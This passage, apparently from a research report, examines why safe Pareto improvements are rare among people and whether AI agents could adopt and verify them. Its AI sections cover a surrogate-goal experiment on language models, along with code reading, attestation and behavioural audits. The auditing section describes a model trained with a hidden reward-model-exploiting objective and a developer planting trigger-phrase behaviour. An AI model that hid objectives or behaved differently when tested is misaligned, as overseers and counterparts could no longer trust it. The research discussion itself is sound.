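| SPIs won't transform human society | Yes, mostly because people can't make the necessary commitments |

If the first answer is right, SPIs are common, but people use them without calling them SPIs. They are actually rare if the last answer is right and people can't make the commitments, in which case parties with better means of committing themselves might use them more.

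### People find it hard to bind themselves

A researcher who discussed the caravan with Kovařík thought that people and institutions can't easily make credible commitments and are bad at acting as if they had different goals. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann similarly thinks people may find it hard to change what they value on purpose, and considers surrogate goals more realistic for advanced AI systems. For example, Bob can announce that he hates to see Alice burn her own money, but Alice knows he can't make himself hate it.

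The commitment has to be very reliable, especially when dealings are repeated. If one merchant promises to treat unarmed bandits like armed ones and then breaks the promise, bandits may go back to carrying weapons against everybody.

An institution can also fail to keep a commitment that its leader intends to honour. Kovařík imagines a head of state who threatens a suicidal war and is stubborn enough to start it, but whose officials may stage a coup rather than carry out the threat. He makes an exception for legal contracts, unless one party is powerful enough to obstruct enforcement.

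If credibility were the main obstacle, SPIs should be rare where they require people to reveal or change their motives, and more common where they require only conduct that a court can check. The fact that humans don't adopt surrogate goals fits this prediction. But credibility does less to explain why firms don't sign token-game contracts, which need only verifiable promises, or why clients don't use Oesterheld's proposed contract for lawyers, which needs only an unusual fee schedule and a ban on other payments.

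### The loser can still start the real fight

A mock contest is useful only if the loser accepts the result. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that getting the loser to accept it is the real obstacle, even in disputes over indivisible prizes. Because war destroys part of the prize, both states would always do better with a lottery that had the same odds, but they may be unable to commit to its result. Powell concludes that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war, although Fearon had allowed that they could be.

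Suppose two evenly matched states draw lots for a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The loser gets nothing if it honours the draw and an expected 40 if it fights. Either state would therefore fight after losing, so the draw would not prevent a war. The draw works only if the loser would forfeit more than 40 by fighting, perhaps because a third party holds a deposit. If one state has a four in five chance of winning a war, fighting is worth 70 to it and 10 to its opponent. The stronger state would then have to deposit more than 70 and the weaker one more than 10.

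A real war can destroy the loser's army and so prevent the loser from trying again. In Powell's terms, a party that uses force can lock in its expected share of future benefits. A mock war leaves both armies intact, so the winner has only the loser's promise to honor the result. If the loser expects to grow stronger, that promise may soon become unreliable.

Some strikes have a similar effect. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020), a survey of economic theories, presents a model in which a union that loses a strike may dissolve. A strike can therefore change the balance of power for years in a way that a negotiated wage does not. In this model, strikes are more likely when the parties care more about the future, which reverses the familiar result that concern for the future helps people cooperate in repeated games. A firm that hopes to break its union would lose that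 chance in a virtual strike, so the virtual strike may not be an improvement for that firm.

If enforcement is the main obstacle, we would expect parties to use mock contests where an outsider can hold the loser to the result, and to avoid them elsewhere. Powell's comparison of arbitration and lawsuits supports this. He writes that parties to a contract dispute will prefer binding arbitration to a lawsuit as long as their chances of winning are roughly the same, but that arbitration has "little to offer" if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway.

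Businesses write arbitration clauses into many commercial contracts before any dispute arises. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries will enforce a foreign arbitrator's award, with limited exceptions. If the arbitrator would decide as a court would, but at lower cost, such a clause is very close to an SPI. This suggests that Kovařík's premise is partly wrong. The enforcement explanation does not easily account for the Mafia lotteries that Fearon mentions, because the families could not ask a court to enforce a draw. Repeated dealings or fear of revenge may have made them accept the result.

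### A real conflict can reveal who is strong

People may also fight to show something they can't show by talking. Since the 1980s, economists have often explained strikes this way. Suppose a firm tells its union that it can't afford a raise, and the union doesn't know whether to believe it. Signing at the lower wage would save the firm $500,000 over the life of the contract. A strike would cost a very profitable firm $100,000 a day and a struggling one $20,000 a day.

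| | Cost to profitable firm | Cost to struggling firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Grant the raise** | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Sit through a ten-day strike** | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| **Sit through a ten-day mock strike at a tenth of the cost** | $100,000 | $20,000 |

A profitable firm would rather grant the raise than endure a ten-day strike, but a struggling firm would rather endure the strike. If the firm holds out, the union therefore learns that it really is struggling. The union would learn nothing from a ten-day mock strike that cost the firm a tenth as much, because both kinds of firm would hold out. The mock strike would have to last ten times as long to distinguish them, and it would then cost the firm as much as the real one.

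This objection applies most strongly to substitutes that return the losses to the parties. A virtual strike that sends the firm's actual profit to outsiders still costs a profitable firm more than a struggling one, so it can reveal the same information as a real strike. Kovařík suggests another solution, in which each side tells its secrets to a trusted third party, who then designs a replacement that is better for both. To stop information from leaking, the third party would not reveal in advance which outcome replaces which.

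It is less clear that strikes serve to reveal information. Chun and colleagues find problems with each type of model in a classification by the economists John Kennan and Robert Wilson.

In screening models of strikes, the union starts with a high demand and lowers it over time, so that profitable firms settle early. These models assume that the union must wait a fixed interval between demands. If it can make a new demand at any moment, strikes almost disappear, and the firm captures nearly all the gains from agreement.

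In signalling models of strikes, a firm delays its offer to prove that it can't pay. Kennan and Wilson showed that such a model produces strikes as long as real ones only if the union's interest rate is implausibly high.

In the attrition model, each side knows its own cost of waiting but not the other's, and the first to give up loses the whole prize. The model captures how a strike can feel like a test of endurance, but it has infinitely many equilibria and no obvious way to choose between them. Its winner-takes-all prize suits a dispute over union recognition better than one over wages.

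A struggling firm can also prove its case more simply by opening its books. Once the poorest firms do this, the union can infer that any firm with closed books is doing better than those firms. The next poorest firms then have a reason to open theirs, and so on until few secrets are left. Chun and colleagues reply that accounting profit differs from the economic profit that matters for wages, so some uncertainty would remain. But they doubt that it would be large enough to explain strikes, because a union can learn a lot about a firm by pooling what its members see at work.

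Strikes can also happen when nobody has anything to reveal. In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Fernandez and Glazer (1989) describe a model in which both sides are rational and know everything relevant, yet in some equilibria the union strikes for several periods before the parties agree. Powell thinks such models explain little without an account of why the parties would end up in a wasteful equilibrium when better ones exist. But that failure to coordinate is the problem SPIs are meant to address, and replacing the strike with something milder would not hide any useful information.

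More information doesn't always bring peace. Powell argues that Britain became readier to fight Germany in the late 1930s as it learned that Hitler wanted more than it would ever concede. A mock contest that revealed this might have made the war start sooner.

Milder conflicts can still be informative. In a model by Chun and colleagues, the parties hold a short trial strike to learn how many workers will walk out and how firmly managers will resist. The trial may lead to a settlement or a bigger strike. In most countries, unions can also keep working under an expired contract and follow its rules to the letter, which hurts the firm without stopping production. According to a model by Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy, unions prefer a full strike when inflation has eroded the old wage or other work is easy to find. This would explain why strikes are more common in good economic times. The model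 also shows that parties sometimes choose a milder conflict because it suits them, without a contract to replace the harsher conflict with it.

### Refusing an offer can make a party look strong

A party may reject an SPI that would help it now because it hopes to get a better one later. Kovařík considers this quite likely when parties meet repeatedly and don't know each other's payoffs. By refusing a good contract, one party may convince the other that it isn't afraid of conflict and that the next offer must be more generous. He doubts that this problem has a simple solution.

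In a model by Calabuig and Olcina, which Chun and colleagues summarise, unions may strike to appear tougher than they are. A few unions are "tough" and strike unless the firm gives them everything above the firm's bare minimum. Normal unions are willing to accept any offer above their own minimum. The firm doesn't know which kind it faces, so it starts with a low offer. A normal union can then strike as a tough one would, and if this convinces the firm that the union is tough, the firm concedes everything above its minimum in later rounds. This imitation can cause several rounds of strikes even when tough unions are very rare, and the strikes last longer when the parties are more patient.

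By accepting a softer form of conflict, a normal union could reveal that it isn't especially tough. If a virtual strike would save the union $20 million this year, but refusing it would preserve a reputation for toughness worth $3 million in each of the next nine years, the union gains by refusing, because the reputation brings in $27 million in total.

If this explanation is right, parties will refuse SPIs mainly at the start of a long relationship, and accept them more often in one-off disputes or once their reputations are settled. The evidence so far is theoretical. Chun and colleagues know of only one paper that explicitly models strikes for reputation, and it does not deal with SPIs. Parties could weaken the signal by signing before any dispute arises, as the Dunbar company and its union did. Accepting such a clause would also reveal little about a firm if every contract in its industry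 contained one.

### The people who decide may not pay for the conflict

An SPI is safe for the principals, but their representatives and leaders have interests of their own. Fearon sets aside the possibility that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he believes it matters a great deal in practice. If a country loses 10 from a war and its leader loses only 1, replacing the war saves the leader at most 1. A leader who becomes more popular by fighting may be worse off if the war is replaced. Similarly, lawyers who charge by the hour earn less from a shorter trial.

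Unions can face the same problem. Chun and colleagues describe an older model by Ashenfelter and Johnson, in which union members expect a larger raise than the firm will pay, and their leaders know this. Signing a poor deal could split the union and weaken its leaders, so the leaders call a strike. The strike shows members that their leaders stood up to management, and as members lose pay, their expectations drop until the leaders can safely sign. A mock strike that returned the lost pay would leave those expectations high. Ashenfelter and Johnson's data fit their prediction that strikes are less frequent when unemployment is high or real wages are growing, but other theories can also explain the effect of unemployment.

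Leaders who want a milder procedure may find that the public won't accept it. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne. The rival candidates could have taken turns, but Fearon thinks this would have broken so many conventions that it was unworkable at home. He also observes that princes often bought, sold and divided land before the age of nationalism, and that later leaders could not do this as easily. A government that surrendered a province because it had lost a simulation would probably face at least as much anger.

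If divided interests were the main obstacle, SPIs should be most common where the decision-maker bears the costs, as in disputes between owner-managed firms. No study in the SPI literature has made this comparison. Lawyers do negotiate high-low agreements, which is some evidence against the explanation, but these agreements leave the trial and its fees in place.

### An ordinary deal may be good enough

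Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if the parliaments in the Demand Game could calculate the value of the default instructions, they could instead bind their commissions to a suitable mixture of efficient outcomes. Such a deal is easier to explain and write down than an artificial table of payoffs.

If people rarely use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) because they can usually reach an ordinary settlement, they should use SPIs only when settlement fails. Most lawsuits and contract talks do end in settlement, and states have also paid to settle disputes. Fearon mentions that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. But McKinley's attempt failed and the war took place, so the availability of a simple deal doesn't explain why parties that fail to reach one have no better fallback.

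The cost of writing the contract may partly explain why such commitments are rare. The joint-cost theory of strikes, which Chun and colleagues also review, holds that unions and firms write procedures in advance for problems that might arise. Because this takes time and money, they cover only the problems that would cost them most. In the Demand Game, the SPI is worth 0.25 to each country if the chance of war is one in 16, but only 0.004 if it is one in 1,000, which may not cover the legal fees. Parties who think a conflict is unlikely will therefore leave the clause out, even though it would help them if one occurred.

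### Is the idea too new, or too unattractive?

Novelty can explain why nobody uses the general theory of SPIs, but not why older ways to soften conflict stayed rare. Surrogate goals date only from 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, so few diplomats or union negotiators can have heard of them. If ignorance were the main obstacle, SPIs should spread as people learn about them. But people have long known about single combat, which is ancient, and the virtual strike, which economists proposed in 1949, and they have seldom used either.

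Psychologists offer a different reason, which is that people find it hard to accept small losses in return for large gains. *Enlarging the Societal Pie Through Wise Legislation*, a paper about why governments miss near-Pareto improvements, makes this argument. It also blames people's tendency to treat negotiations as a fight over a fixed pie, prefer the status quo, and judge harm from action more severely than harm from inaction. Its examples include organ donation, free trade and protecting endangered species.

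An exact SPI leaves no one worse off, so reluctance to accept small losses shouldn't stop anyone from adopting one. That reluctance matters more for approximate versions, such as a surrogate goal that makes threats slightly easier to make. The other habits could apply to exact SPIs too. A negotiator who thinks the pie is fixed may assume that anything the opponent likes must be bad, and a leader may fear blame for an unfamiliar procedure more than for an ordinary war. These are reasonable guesses, but the paper is about legislation and does not test how rivals respond to an offer to soften their conflict.

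### What the law forbids

According to Kovařík, SPIs are rare in business deals because they would violate antitrust law in most countries, since conflict between companies often benefits their customers. This is right for price wars. An SPI that replaced a price war with a higher agreed price would benefit both firms but harm their customers, whose interests are not part of the definition of an SPI.

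In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal even if the price was reasonable. In the Socony-Vacuum case of 1940, oil companies defended a scheme to buy up surplus petrol as a way to stop ruinous price cutting, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits and voids agreements that restrict competition unless they qualify for an exemption, so a firm could not enforce a prohibited agreement in court.

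Antitrust law can apply even to the settlement of a lawsuit. In FTC v. Actavis (2013), the maker of a branded drug had paid potential competitors, who dropped their challenge to its patent and agreed to stay off the market for several years. The companies preferred this to a trial, but patients could end up paying more. The Supreme Court held that such a settlement can violate antitrust law and that courts must examine its effects.

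However, this explanation does not apply to all business disputes. Firms are normally allowed to agree to arbitrate a contract dispute or hold a shorter trial, because neither agreement limits competition for customers. Kovařík mentions negative advertising as a conflict that firms might all be glad to avoid. An agreement to stop it would be legally risky, because critical advertisements can inform buyers, but US courts do not automatically condemn every limit on advertising. In a 1999 case about limits on dentists' advertising, the Supreme Court called for a fuller inquiry into their effects. Antitrust law also has little to do with wars, divorces or most bargaining between unions and employers.

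Kovařík also argues that SPIs often involve blackmail, so people may avoid them for fear of admitting to something illegal or immoral. Extortion is a crime in most legal systems. In England, for example, a person who makes an unwarranted demand with menaces can go to prison for up to 14 years. Bandits who signed a contract about how to conduct future robberies would give prosecutors written evidence, and no court would enforce the contract. A victim can usually escape a contract signed under duress.

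Rules that protect settlement talks would probably not help the bandits. In US federal courts, Rule of Evidence 408 generally stops a party from using an offer of compromise to prove a disputed claim. The rule applies to claims that already exist, and a plan for future threats doesn't settle an existing claim.

But much of bargaining involves lawful threats, such as to strike, sue or walk away, and extortion law doesn't make contracts about these unenforceable. A potential victim can also prepare for unlawful threats without admitting to any crime. Companies buy kidnap and ransom insurance, which is lawful in many countries, although British law forbids insurers to reimburse ransoms paid to terrorists. Insurers usually require customers to keep the policy secret, because kidnappers might target people who have one. A surrogate goal has to be public to work, so a target that fears attracting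 new threats has a practical reason to avoid adopting one, even where the law allows it.

Criminal law may also reduce the need for SPIs. The researcher who discussed the caravan with Kovařík thought that credible threats are uncommon in modern life because societies have chosen to prevent them instead of making them less harmful. For someone with good police protection, prevention is better than a surrogate goal because it removes both the harm and the payment.

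### Which explanations matter most

The difficulty of enforcement is the best-supported explanation, because it accounts for why commercial parties, who can rely on courts, often agree in advance to a cheaper contest, while states seldom do. This obstacle is structural, since any party that can profitably reopen a lost dispute will be tempted to, however intelligent it is, unless something binds it. Private information and reputation are structural too, but research on strikes leaves it uncertain how often they cause costly conflict, and some substitutes for conflict still test the parties' strength.

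People also can't rewrite their motives or show them to an opponent, and they may distrust unfamiliar procedures or not know about SPIs. The inability to change or reveal motives convincingly explains why people don't use surrogate goals, but there is little evidence for distrust or ignorance as explanations. Divided interests are a moderately convincing explanation. They arise wherever one party decides and another bears the loss, but a better contract between the two can sometimes align their interests.

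SPIs add little if ordinary settlements, arbitration and the police already prevent most of the damage. This is probably true of everyday disputes within a working legal system, which supports Kovařík's guess. It is much less convincing for wars and other conflicts that no court can stop, where people have neither solved the problem by other means nor found a reliable way to make a mock contest binding.

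## Can AI agents be given such commitments, and can others check them?

People can't easily change what they care about, but a developer can instruct or retrain an AI agent. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to a surrogate threat as they would to the default threat. They believe this is the first experiment on surrogate goals or other SPIs.

In each of the 101 scenarios, someone threatens the agent's user, and the agent can only give in or refuse. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy a listing in its online directory. ScamCo's default threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself. Its surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money.

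The researchers first had to adjust how the models behaved without a surrogate goal. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which makes a surrogate goal trivial because the agent already treats both threats alike. Even strong models often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly or empty ones. As a result, the experiment tests whether a method can carry a given pattern of responses over to surrogate threats, but doesn't show how the models would respond to threats without these instructions.

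### Four ways to give a model a surrogate goal

The simplest method is to explain surrogate goals in a single prompt and instruct the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 exactly like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user. The prompt also includes examples that distinguish surrogate threats from ordinary threats and from harmless requests.

Another method is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers recorded how often a model gave in to each default threat, and trained it to give in to the matching surrogate threat equally often. If a model gave in to the threat of rumours in 5 trials out of 20, it should learn to give in to the burning threat about a quarter of the time. They also trained it to keep its old responses to default threats and to refuse pointless threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing.

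The remaining two methods use a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model several times and passes text between the calls. The scaffold has three steps:

1. **Detection.** The model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. **Translation.** If it does, a fresh call to the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one that would cost the threatener the same amount.
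3. **Response.** Another fresh call answers the rewritten threat, without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals. If detection found nothing, this call sees the original text.

In one version, the same model does all three steps. In the other, a model fine-tuned on 71 pairs of threats does the translation.

Separate calls help because the input to the model that makes the decision doesn't reveal that the threat is a surrogate one. If detection and translation were perfect, that model would receive an ordinary threat whether the original was ordinary or surrogate, and so would respond in the same way. If a model did everything in one conversation, its context would show that burned money can't hurt its user, and it might refuse more often. An explanation of surrogate goals could also make its responses more like game theorists' writing about threats.

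The response step also meets the part of Kovařík's condition that concerns representatives, though not the part that concerns principals.

### How closely did the responses match?

For each scenario, let *p* be the probability that the original model gives in to the default threat, and *q* the probability that the model with a surrogate goal gives in to the surrogate threat. The error is the average of (*q* − *p*)² over all scenarios.

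The researchers estimated each probability from 20 samples, so chance alone can make two identical models look different. If *p* and *q* are both 50%, the squared difference between the two sample averages will still be 0.025 on average, which looks like a gap of about 16 percentage points. To correct for this, the researchers subtract an estimate of the chance variation. If x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, *s*<sub>x</sub>² and *s*<sub>y</sub>² the sample variances, and *n* the number of samples for each threat, the estimate for one scenario is

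(x̄ − ȳ)² − *s*<sub>x</sub>²/*n* − *s*<sub>y</sub>²/*n*.

This is right on average, but it can be negative when the true difference is close to zero. A true error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning had the lowest error, the scaffold came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. This order was consistent across the models tested. The results on this and the other tests were as follows:

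| Test | Single prompt | Fine-tuning | Three-step scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats surrogate threats like default threats | Much worse than the others | Best | Close second |
| Leaves responses to default threats unchanged | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Doesn't give in more to pointless threats | Depends on the model | Good | Good |
| Change in behaviour when money may burn without a threat | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | About 9% | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
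| Effect on ability benchmarks | Large drop for some models | Little or none | Little or none |

The test of Baumann's non-interference requirement used 1,216 separate scenarios that involve money but no threat, many of them about accidental fires or artists who plan to burn banknotes. The scaffold did best on this test because it leaves the model's behaviour alone unless it detects a surrogate threat. The researchers think a change of more than 10% would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

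The ability benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, mostly because it refused more questions, while the similarly capable GPT-4 was unaffected. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, only the single prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with 197 statements on topics such as seeking influence or deferring to experts. No method changed the answers much, but the single prompt made GPT-4 refuse to answer far more often.

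The scaffold worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. The researchers still favour the scaffold overall because it has the fewest side effects. They also found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the stronger GPT-4.

### Is a small error small enough?

Even an error of 3 percentage points could make a surrogate goal fail. In the example of Bob and Alice, Alice gains $300 if Bob's agent gives in and would spend $100 on advertisements if it refuses. Suppose the agent gives in to 60% of advertising threats but only 57% of burning threats. Alice then expects $140 from threatening to advertise and about $128 from threatening to burn $99, so she will go back to threatening to advertise. To make burning money as attractive to her, the agent would have to treat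 about $72 burned like $100 of advertising. If it gave in to both kinds of threat equally often, treating $99 burned like $100 of advertising would be enough.

If the agent errs in the other direction and gives in 63% of the time, Alice will threaten to burn money, but her expected gain rises to about $152, partly at Bob's expense. The squared error doesn't distinguish between these two cases. The average error can also be low even if the error is large in one kind of scenario, and a threatener who discovers this can make that kind of threat.

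Nobody in the experiment chose which threat to make, so it didn't test whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening it. The researchers suggest that a later study could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

Another limitation is the age of the models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the several generations of stronger models released since then. A newer model may follow the single prompt well enough to make the scaffold unnecessary. It may also be better at recognising that it is being tested, or more likely to refuse any request that involves a threat.

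The response step may be harder to isolate in agents that work for days at a time. Such an agent might search its user's email, find the original message, and learn that ScamCo only threatened to burn money. The researchers used only single-decision scenarios and leave longer ones to future work.

### What can the other side check?

To decide whether to believe that Bob's agent has the surrogate goal, Alice might look for four kinds of evidence:

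| Check | What it can show | Is it possible for a large neural network now? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | How a program would treat any opponent | For the scaffold around the network, but not for the network itself |
| Proving which program is running | That the agent Bob described is the one that acts | Yes, with special hardware that Alice has to trust |
| Auditing behaviour | How the agent responds in the situations tested | Yes, but an audit can miss rare or hidden behaviour |
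| Rerunning the agent with one fact changed | What it would have done if, for example, Alice had declined an SPI | For a saved copy of the agent, but not for its developer's earlier choices |

### Reading the code

A short program's code can be very strong evidence of how it will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies a library of eight programs, including CooperateBot and DefectBot, and proves the outcome for every pair. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers wrote some by hand, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models produced others. Readers don't have to trust that agent, because Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepts only valid ones. In principle, a party could therefore send its counterpart a program with a proof of how the program behaves.

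Code can also mislead a careless reader. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models submit programs to play such games, and tested how well the models could predict and classify the strategies in other programs. Some of the strategies that emerged were cooperative and others were deceptive. A party that relies on reading code therefore has to be skilled enough to see through its opponent's attempts to disguise it.

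A large neural network is much harder to read because nobody can work out from its billions of numbers how it will answer every threat. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove their guarantees for renegotiation programs by assuming that each player can read the other's source code precisely, so the guarantees don't apply directly to neural networks.

The scaffold avoids part of this problem. Its code and prompts are short enough for Alice to read, and she can see that the same model, with the same prompt, answers both default threats and translated ones. She doesn't need to know how often that model gives in. She still has to check that detection and translation work, but these are narrow tasks whose answers a person can inspect.

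### Proving which program is running

Bob could show Alice one agent and use another. To rule this out, he can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's files, which would change if he altered them, and run the agent on a processor that can sign a statement identifying the software it has loaded. This technique is called remote attestation. Alice has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and trust that Bob hasn't tampered with the machine, which may be in his own building. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model or requiring special hardware, but for large models, generating the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.

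These methods identify the program but don't show how it will behave. They also don't prevent Bob from overruling his agent. If the agent agrees to leave the market and Bob stays anyway, Alice gains nothing from knowing which agent made the promise. The commitment is binding only if the agent's decision takes effect without Bob's further consent, for example because a third party already holds the money or property at stake.

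### Auditing behaviour

Alice could also test the agent by sending it many threats of both kinds. By the usual statistical standard, she would need about 4,200 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 57%. This is feasible with an AI agent that starts afresh each time, but not with a human negotiator, who would remember the earlier trials.

Bob has a reason to refuse such tests, because Alice would also learn from them exactly how large a threat she needs to make. A neutral auditor could run the tests and report only whether the agent treats the two kinds of threat alike.

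Tests of this kind reveal little about situations nobody thinks to test. Bob could train his agent to behave well until it sees a particular phrase. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes an attempt to find something similar. Researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including things the researchers had not trained it to do. Four other teams then investigated it without knowing its objective.

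Three of the teams found the objective. The fourth did not, but it could only send the model questions and had no access to its internal workings or training data. One model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, but a bargaining opponent will usually have no more access than the fourth team. The auditors also knew they were looking for a hidden objective in a model that another team had built for the exercise. A developer that wants to deceive its counterparts may hide one more carefully.

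*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively from either an agent's behaviour or its internal states. If that is right, no audit could establish that Bob's agent really minds burned money. But Alice only needs to know that the agent gives in to threats to burn money as often as to comparable advertising threats, and she can measure that without deciding whether it has goals.

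### What would it have done otherwise?

DiGiovanni's proposed conditions for demands require a counterpart to know what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. This is easier to learn about an AI agent than about a person, because if Bob saves a complete copy of his agent, including its instructions and memory, an auditor can run the copy again with one fact changed.

To check participation independence, the auditor would tell the copy that Alice has declined the SPI, but only at the point where the real agent learned that she had accepted. To check foreknowledge independence, the auditor would tell the copy this before it set its demands. Most language-model agents behave somewhat randomly, so the auditor would have to run each case many times and compare the averages. The results would be unreliable if the copy could tell that the auditor had altered the case.

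However, no saved copy can show which agent Bob would have trained if he had never heard of SPIs. Suppose he chose the more stubborn of two models because he expected an SPI to make clashes harmless. That model might still make the same demands in every rerun and pass both tests. Alice would need evidence about Bob's decisions, such as dated records showing that he chose the model before SPIs were an option.

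The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) leaves open whether surrogate goals need such checks. The scaffold suggests that surrogate goals may need them less than renegotiation programs do, since Alice can observe the agent's actual responses to both kinds of threat.

### Agents that sign contracts

Contracts avoid some of these difficulties because the parties have to check only each other's conduct. Several recent experiments test whether language models cooperate more when they have binding agreements, but none tests an SPI in the strict sense.

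In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to support cooperation. The agents could play repeatedly with the same partner, play with changing partners whose records they could see, hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or sign a contract for payments that depend on what each agent does. Six models, each matched with every other, played four games in which selfish players do badly, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

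Without any of these arrangements, all the models defected throughout. Contracts and mediators were the most effective among capable models, while repeated play produced far less cooperation when partners varied. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 1.5, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

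In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to self-interest, so the arrangements didn't depend on the models being generous. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common, and cooperation increased. This is encouraging given Kovařík's worry that competition will favour harder bargainers, although in his example the SPI itself makes resistance more profitable, whereas these contracts make defection less profitable. In all four games, standard theory also gives a single prediction for what selfish players will do without an agreement, so the games leave out the main difficulty in Chicken, where the players may expect different outcomes.

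*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tests agents that write their own terms. Two copies of the same model cross a board of 16 squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player has red chips, the other has blue chips, and each also has two green chips. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and every leftover chip earns 5. On half of the 80 boards, only the red player can reach the goal alone. On some of the other boards both players can, and on some neither can.

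On those lopsided boards, the red player needs a reason to help the blue player. Suppose the red player can finish alone by the shortest route and score 70, while the blue player is one red chip short and would score nothing. If the blue player offers two blue chips for one red chip, the red player finishes with 75 points and the blue player with 65. With an equal exchange of chips, the red player would still score 70.

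Without a contract, a player can promise to pay for its partner's later steps and then break the promise. The study therefore offers three kinds of binding contract, which the players have up to eight turns to negotiate:

- One lists the squares that each player will pay for. The game makes the payments automatically, and a player that has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
- Another leaves the agreement in ordinary language. A separate language model rereads the negotiation at every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
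- The last transfers up to 20 points from a player that reaches the goal to the other player.

Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the study finds that contracts can produce better joint results than ordinary trading, and that the models perform poorly on lopsided boards. One measure is whether both players score higher than they could have with no interaction. This is close to a test for a Pareto improvement, but it compares the result with playing alone, not with the trades the players would otherwise have made. The contracts also aren't safe in the SPI sense, because the penalty for running out of chips can leave a player worse off than if it had never signed.

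A veto protects the parties more directly. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play the representatives of three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group received a known fallback payoff.

In all 60 games, the representative whose group was at risk requested a plan that would benefit everyone. The proposer usually offered something else, and only 6 games ended in a mutually beneficial agreement. Ali then gave a second copy of the proposer the same information and a count of how many groups each plan would benefit. The number of these agreements rose to 31 of 60, but two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer picking at random would have offered one of them about 30 times.

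The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose voted against each of the other 83. In an earlier study with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at one group's expense, while only two passed under a unanimity rule, and both helped everyone.

In these games, the models recognised harmful deals much more reliably than they proposed good ones. This would suit SPIs, since a party offered one only has to check it. But Ali's voters knew exactly what they would get by refusing, whereas parties to an SPI usually don't know what their default would bring.

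## What would adoption require of AI developers and principals?

AI agents remove some of the obstacles that keep people from using safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Other obstacles come from the people behind the agents, and one of these will probably grow. The table gives a rough judgement on each obstacle.

| Obstacle | When AI agents bargain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Shrinks, unless the loser can still fight | Developers can give an agent new motives, and others can test it |
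| Private information | Shrinks a little | An agent can inspect secrets without keeping them, but only those it gets to see |
| Hidden influence by the principal | Grows | A principal can cheaply try many agents and keep the toughest |
| Legal limits | Stay | Competition and extortion law apply to the people and firms behind the agents |
| Leaders who don't bear the costs | Stay | The same leaders instruct the agents, and developers have interests of their own |

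### Credibility and private information

People find it hard to prove what they want, and this may be where AI agents can improve on them most. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests several commitments that advanced AIs might make but people can't. For example, a developer could fine-tune an agent to hold a surrogate goal, or an agent could hand its remaining decisions to a successor that already has one. An agent could also commit in stages, first to broad norms of impartial bargaining that its developer publishes and others can audit, and then to exact demands once it knows more about its counterpart.

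Whether the loser will honour the result still depends on what is at stake. DiGiovanni mentions disputes over computing power, legal settlements, and the instructions for a successor AI that the two sides train jointly. If two companies' agents draw lots for time on a shared data centre, the scheduling software can apply the result without asking either company again. A court can enforce a legal settlement. But if two governments' agents simulate a war over a province, the losing government may still use its army.

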